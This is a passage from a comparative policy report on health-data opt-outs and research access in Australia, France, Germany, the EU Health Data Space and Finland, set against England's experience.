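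OAIC's *Annual report of the Australian Information Commissioner's activities*, by the privacy regulator that oversees the system, records that the government extended the deadline to 15 November. It later extended it again, to 31 January 2019. Meanwhile the number of refusals climbed:

| Date | People who had opted out | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2018 | About 900,000 | Healthcare IT News |
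| October 2018 | About 1.1 million | The New Daily |
| 31 January 2019 | 2,517,921 | iTnews |

iTnews' *Millions opt-out of My Health Record* gives the number of people eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, as 25,459,544. The final rate was therefore 9.9%, up from 3% in September, as Healthcare IT News' *More than 2.5M Australians opt out of MHR system* points out. According to The New Daily's *My Health Record opt-outs top 2.5 million* (2019), another 300,000 people had cancelled a record that already existed. If none of them was in the first total, about 11% of eligible people had refused or given up a record.

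More than half of the refusals came after the government had promised to fix the law. The amendments may still have reassured some people, because the longer deadline also gave people more time to refuse, and many first learned from the debate that they had a choice. The trials had been a poor guide because they took place before the system was in the national news.

Kelsey's agency considered the outcome a success, since the health minister had hoped for 90% participation. ANAO also reports that nine in ten Australians have a record and that 16,400 healthcare organisations use the system. These figures measure access better than usefulness, because a record can have little in it. In 2025 Parliament passed a "sharing by default" law allowing the government to require test results to be uploaded, which suggests that many were still missing six years after the deadline.

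Research was always a secondary aim. In 2018 the Australian government published rules for research use that excluded insurers and purely commercial uses, and let people keep a record for treatment while withholding it from research. Releases under those rules have been slow, so Australia's experience provides little evidence of how patients react when researchers or AI developers start using such a system.

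### France: seven years of argument about Microsoft

France's Health Data Hub is closer to the English research schemes. It helps researchers, public institutions and companies obtain health data for projects in the public interest, and provides secure systems for analysing them. Parliament created it by a law of 24 July 2019. Its main source is the national health data system (SNDS), which combines health insurance claims, hospital stays and causes of death. The SNDS records use codes instead of names.

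France's national health database, the SNDS, includes patients by default, but they can object to the use of their data for research. France does not seem to publish how many have objected. An expert committee reviews each project's scientific case and public interest, and the data protection authority, the CNIL, authorises projects that do not fit a standard procedure.

The controversy was about the company that stored the data. In 2019 the government chose Microsoft's Azure cloud without a competitive tender. American law can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Europe. The CNIL therefore declined to approve a permanent transfer of the full national dataset, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS.

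Opponents also asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the platform. It refused in October 2020. The court accepted that American intelligence agencies might demand data from Microsoft, but considered the project useful enough at the height of the pandemic to continue with stronger safeguards. The health minister then promised to move the platform off Microsoft. The MP Aurélien Lopez-Liguori later complained in a parliamentary question that the promised 18 months had passed with no result.

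On 21 December 2023 the CNIL approved Microsoft as the host for some health insurance data, but only for a single research database and for three years. It agreed reluctantly, having been told that no European company could meet the project's needs in time. Lopez-Liguori nonetheless presents the approval as a surrender. The Conseil d'État rejected a challenge to the decision in 2024. In March 2025 the CNIL also approved French participation in Darwin EU, a European programme for studying medicines. Emmanuel Maurel, in *Hébergement des données de santé par Microsoft*, objected in the National Assembly that Microsoft would host the data of 10 million French people.

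Parliament forced the change. ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* explains that a 2024 law requires organisations handling sensitive data to use cloud providers that foreign governments cannot reach. The government launched a tender for a new host and planned to have it working by summer 2026.

That date has also slipped. In April 2026 the hub chose Scaleway, a French company, after testing it against more than 350 technical criteria. The hub announced that it would then be able to manage its own copy of the main SNDS database between the end of 2026 and the beginning of 2027 (Health Data Hub, 2026). Minutes of its general assembly on 7 May repeat those dates (Health Data Hub, 2026). Its annual report for 2025 describes a gradual departure from Azure during 2026 (Health Data Hub, 2026).

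Scaleway, which is to replace Microsoft as host of the French Health Data Hub, does not yet have SecNumCloud, a French security qualification for cloud services with conditions designed to protect them from foreign laws. Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub* reports that Scaleway holds the separate certificate required for health data, but had only shown a credible plan for obtaining SecNumCloud.

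The French Health Data Hub had considered leaving Microsoft from the beginning. In a November 2019 study, which it later published (Health Data Hub, 2024), it planned to write its algorithms with standard tools that did not depend on the host and expected to reuse part of the platform elsewhere. The move will still have taken more than six years from the minister's promise. Much of the delay was political and legal, because ministers had to decide which protections to demand and then wait for French companies to provide them. England's plan to replace Palantir by 2029 is technically harder, because hospitals run daily work on Palantir's software, whereas Microsoft mainly supplied the French hub with computing power and storage.

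Researchers also had slower access to data while the dispute continued, since the hub expects its own copy of the database to speed up access greatly. The regulator withheld the full dataset because of what a foreign government might do, not because of any known leak or American request for the data.

### Germany: security flaws and few objections

Germany introduced its electronic patient record, the *elektronische Patientenakte* or ePA, in 2021. Few people signed up, so in 2025 the health insurance funds created a record for every member who had not objected. Doctors, hospitals and pharmacies use the record to treat patients. Since 1 October 2025 they have had to add certain documents, such as test results and doctors' letters, according to DocCheck's *ePA ein lückenhaftes Wesen*. The federal agency gematik sets the technical rules, and the federal data protection commissioner and regional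 regulators supervise the system's privacy.

In December 2024, just before the launch, two security researchers told the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, that they had found several ways into other people's records. An attacker could obtain health cards or practice credentials under false pretences, and could then exploit a flaw in how the system checked card numbers to open any patient's record without the card. In principle, this put more than 70 million records at risk.

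gematik added safeguards, and the launch began with pilot practices in January 2025 before it went nationwide on 29 April. The next day the researchers showed that they could get round one of the new safeguards by using an electronic substitute for the insurance card. gematik shut off that route. The researchers were demonstrating the flaws, not stealing records, but they had found a serious weakness in the repaired system within a day of its launch.

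Most Germans with statutory insurance have not opted out of the electronic patient record (ePA). gematik's *Ein Jahr ePA für alle* (2026) reports almost 73 million records in April 2026, including about 300,000 for people with private insurance, who do not get one automatically. Roughly 74 or 75 million people have statutory insurance, so, by subtraction, an estimated 2% or 3% of them have no record. This is not an official objection rate, and insurance funds gave the press higher figures in 2025, at around 5%.

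Low objection rates do not show that people are enthusiastic about the record. In February 2026, the federation of consumer organisations (vzbv, 2026) asked 1,000 insured people who had heard of the record how they managed it. Of those who did not manage it themselves, 75% said this was because they had not yet looked into it. The security flaws may have had little effect on objections partly because few people were paying attention.

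Doctors are using the record more. Up to 93,000 medical and dental practices opened records each week in April 2026, compared with about 84,000 the previous October. According to DocCheck, gematik's 2026 survey found that nearly 70% of practices used the system intensively, but only about half of hospitals used it continuously. gematik counts more than 100 million documents uploaded since the start, which is only about 1.4 per record, and many records are presumably still empty.

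German patients can keep the record for treatment and object separately to its use for research, according to the official patient information, GKV-Spitzenverband's *Informationsmaterial nach § 343 Abs.1a SGB V* (2026). The law provides for pseudonymised copies to go to a national research data centre, where approved users may work on them for purposes of public benefit, including training and testing AI systems for healthcare. The 30 June version of Mobil Krankenkasse's *Informationsmaterial nach § 343 Abs.1a SGB V* (2026) still put the start date for research use in a section on next steps and future possibilities. The present objection rate is therefore weak evidence of how many patients will refuse once releases begin.

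Projekt 29's *Elektronische Patientenakte bekannt, aber noch nicht verstanden* reports a more encouraging survey by the German data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider. More than two thirds of respondents said they were willing to provide pseudonymised data for research. She also concluded that giving patients more settings would not lead them to switch everything off. However, surveys of what people intend to do have been unreliable in England, and they are probably not much better in Germany.

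### The European Health Data Space

The EU adopted a regulation on a European Health Data Space (EHDS) on 11 February 2025. It gives patients and doctors access to records across borders and sets common rules for secondary use of health data. Each country must have at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides who may use the data and issues permits. Hospitals and other data holders must supply the data that a permit covers.

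A Spanish company that wanted to use records from Spain, France and Finland to train a model to predict hospital readmissions could send one application to the Spanish access body. The French and Finnish bodies would receive it automatically, and each would decide on its own country's data. The company would have to name everyone who would see the records, explain the expected benefit and describe its safeguards. It would get anonymous data unless it could show that its purpose required pseudonymised records, in which case only the access body or a trusted third party could hold the key.

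Each body would have three months to decide after receiving a complete application. The data holders would then have three months to hand over the records, and the body would have two more to make them available. The process would take up to eight months, or 14 if the decision and the handover were each extended by the permitted three months. The bodies can also set a longer period for making the records available.

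The company could work on the records only inside a secure processing environment, the EU's term for a secure data environment. The environment must log what users do and keep access logs for at least a year. The access body must check anything the company asks to download and may release only non-personal data. UK Biobank's platform had no such check before volunteers' records appeared for sale in 2026.

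#### What developers may and may not do

The permitted purposes include public health, official statistics, policymaking, teaching, improving care and scientific research. Only public bodies may use data for the first three. The definition of research expressly covers product development and the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including in AI systems and medical devices. Commercial companies can use the data for research, which must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, with the aim of benefiting people such as patients and health workers.

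The regulation bans using the data for marketing, for decisions that harm the people concerned, and for developing harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. It also bans using the data to deny someone insurance, raise their premiums or discriminate against them in a job offer. A company that breaks these bans, takes personal data out of the secure environment or tries to identify a patient faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The access body can also cancel the company's permit and exclude it for up to five years.

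These rules do not settle what happens to the trained model. The company may take only non-personal data out of the secure environment, so it would have to show that the model did not contain patients' records. Foresight raised the same problem, which remains unsolved. The Commission could address it in the technical requirements for secure environments, which it must adopt by 26 March 2027.

#### An opt-out with a long delay

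People will be able to opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and change their minds later. The opt-out covers both research and planning, as England's national data opt-out does. Unlike England's, it also applies to records that hospitals must supply by law, and to pseudonymised records if the data holder can still tell which are the patient's.

Under the EU opt-out, a country may pass a law that lets public bodies, and others working for them, use the records of people who have opted out. The purpose must be public health, policymaking, statistics or research of important public interest, and the body must have no other timely and effective way to get equivalent data. The protection the opt-out gives will therefore vary by country.

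The second exception is that an opt-out does not affect a permit that an access body has already issued. A permit can last up to 10 years, with one extension of up to 10 more. A patient who opts out the day after the Spanish company receives its permit could therefore remain in its data for up to 20 years. Removing records halfway through a study can spoil it, but few patients would guess that their choice could take so long to have its full effect.

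Data holders also do not have to identify people in coded datasets just to apply an opt-out, if they no longer need to know who those people are. This avoids making the data less private, but leaves some people who opted out in the datasets.

#### The timetable

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | Countries must have named their access bodies, and the Commission must have set the main technical rules |
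| 26 March 2029 | Permits and the opt-out begin for most types of data |
| 26 March 2031 | The rules extend to further types, including genetic and clinical trial data |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join the network |

The Commission is writing the detailed rules. A regulation of 18 September 2026 covers how data holders must describe their datasets, according to *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2098* (2026) from Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU law. Earlier that month the Commission published draft rules for HealthData@EU, the network linking the access bodies, and invited comments until 29 September, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). The research partnership EP PerMed lists guidelines that an EU-funded project has written for the new bodies, including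 one on the opt-out.

### Finland's permit authority as a precedent

Finland's Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data, which took effect in May 2019, created a permit authority called Findata. Peija Haaramo (2023), in *Secondary use of social and health care data*, described it as the world's first one-stop shop for permits covering all of a country's health and social care data. According to the government's service portal Suomi.fi, researchers need Findata's permission to combine registers from several controllers or to use data from private providers. They analyse pseudonymised records in a secure environment and may take out only anonymous results.

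Finland's system works, and companies use it as well as universities. ICT&health's *Finnish success formula for secure data sharing in healthcare* describes how a state research institute used Finnish records to develop a faster way to recognise strokes. *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), by Quantify Research, a company that obtains data through Findata, reports figures from the authority's annual review. In 2024 Findata received 316 applications and made 340 decisions, including 114 new permits and 183 changes to existing ones. The fastest decision took 10 days and the median was 82 days, just within the EU's future limit of three months.

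Researchers have been less satisfied than these figures suggest. Brück, Sanmark and colleagues (2024), in *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*, counted the study permits that Finnish university hospitals approved from 2014 to 2023 and those that Findata issued from 2020. They compared the periods before and after the stricter new rules and concluded that these had reduced registry-based research. They present this as a warning for the EHDS, which resembles the Finnish act.

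The law may not explain the whole decline in their before-and-after comparison. The pandemic began within a year of the act and disrupted hospitals and research, and a single permit can cover data that once needed several. But complaints from other groups are consistent with their findings. *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, a note by the Finnish law firm Dittmar & Indrenius, reports that critics found the act unclear and difficult to apply. Parliament responded with a reform covering applications, anonymisation, costs, clinical research and cooperation with other countries.

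Finland has relied on the general right to object under data protection law and has had no separate opt-out for secondary use, so its experience is not a test of the EU's opt-out. It does show that a central permit body can become a bottleneck even when it decides most cases within three months. Findata's median covers only the time to a decision, and researchers must then wait for the data.

### What can be compared with England

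The published opt-out rates look comparable, but people in each country were refusing something different:

| Country and date | Rate | Share of | What people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, June 1999 | 3.3% | Residents | A company's research database |
| Australia, January 2019 | 9.9% | People eligible for Medicare | A shared record for treatment |
| Germany, April 2026 | About 2–3%, by subtraction | People with statutory insurance | A shared record for treatment |
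| England, May 2026 | 5.62% | GP patients | Use of confidential data for research and planning |

Opt-out rates are not enough to conclude that Australians trust their health service less than the English do, or that Germans trust theirs more. Australians who opted out gave up a record that might have helped in an emergency, whereas opting out in England does not affect a patient's own care. The Australian rate is more striking because it was higher despite this disadvantage, but Australians also faced much more publicity and deadline pressure. England's rate nearly doubled in the one month when it had a similar deadline.

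Iceland's database is the closest match for care.data. Both schemes presumed consent, offered companies a role, relied on codes to protect detailed records, and faced opposition from doctors. Unlike care.data, Iceland's scheme gave one company an exclusive licence and planned to link the records to genetic data, in a country where many people could recognise a neighbour from a few facts. An Icelandic court could also test the act against a written constitution, whereas a patient bringing the same case against care.data would have had a much harder task because English judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament.

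The source of the records may explain more. France and Finland built their systems largely on insurance claims and registers that public bodies already held. Family doctors did not have to hand over patients' notes, so they had none to withhold, as English GPs threatened to do in 2013 and 2021. England has also had less trouble with its central hospital data than with GP records. Using data that public bodies already hold does not prevent every kind of opposition, however, and a dispute over its supplier still delayed France's programme for years.

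Another plausible difference is that German and Australian patients can open their record, check what it contains and hide parts of it, while care.data and the 2021 scheme offered patients a leaflet or a web page. This may matter less than it seems, since in the German survey, most people who did not manage their record had never looked into it. Germany's separate objection to research is perhaps the more useful feature to copy, because patients who distrust researchers can refuse research use and still keep a record that their doctors need. It also keeps people from leaving research over disputes about treatment systems, as some did in England over Palantir.

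Speed is no easier to compare between countries than opt-outs are. Findata serves a country of fewer than six million people, where most of a person's records share a single identity number and have been in national registers for decades. The NHS in England covers ten times as many people and thousands of separate data controllers. An English permit body therefore might not match Findata's 82 days, and bad management may not be the only cause of England's delays.

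Better figures should be available in the 2030s. Every health data access body in the EU will have to publish a report every two years, in a common format, with the number of permits it refused, the fines it imposed, the average wait for data and the number of AI applications developed with that data. England will have no duty to publish the same figures but could choose to.
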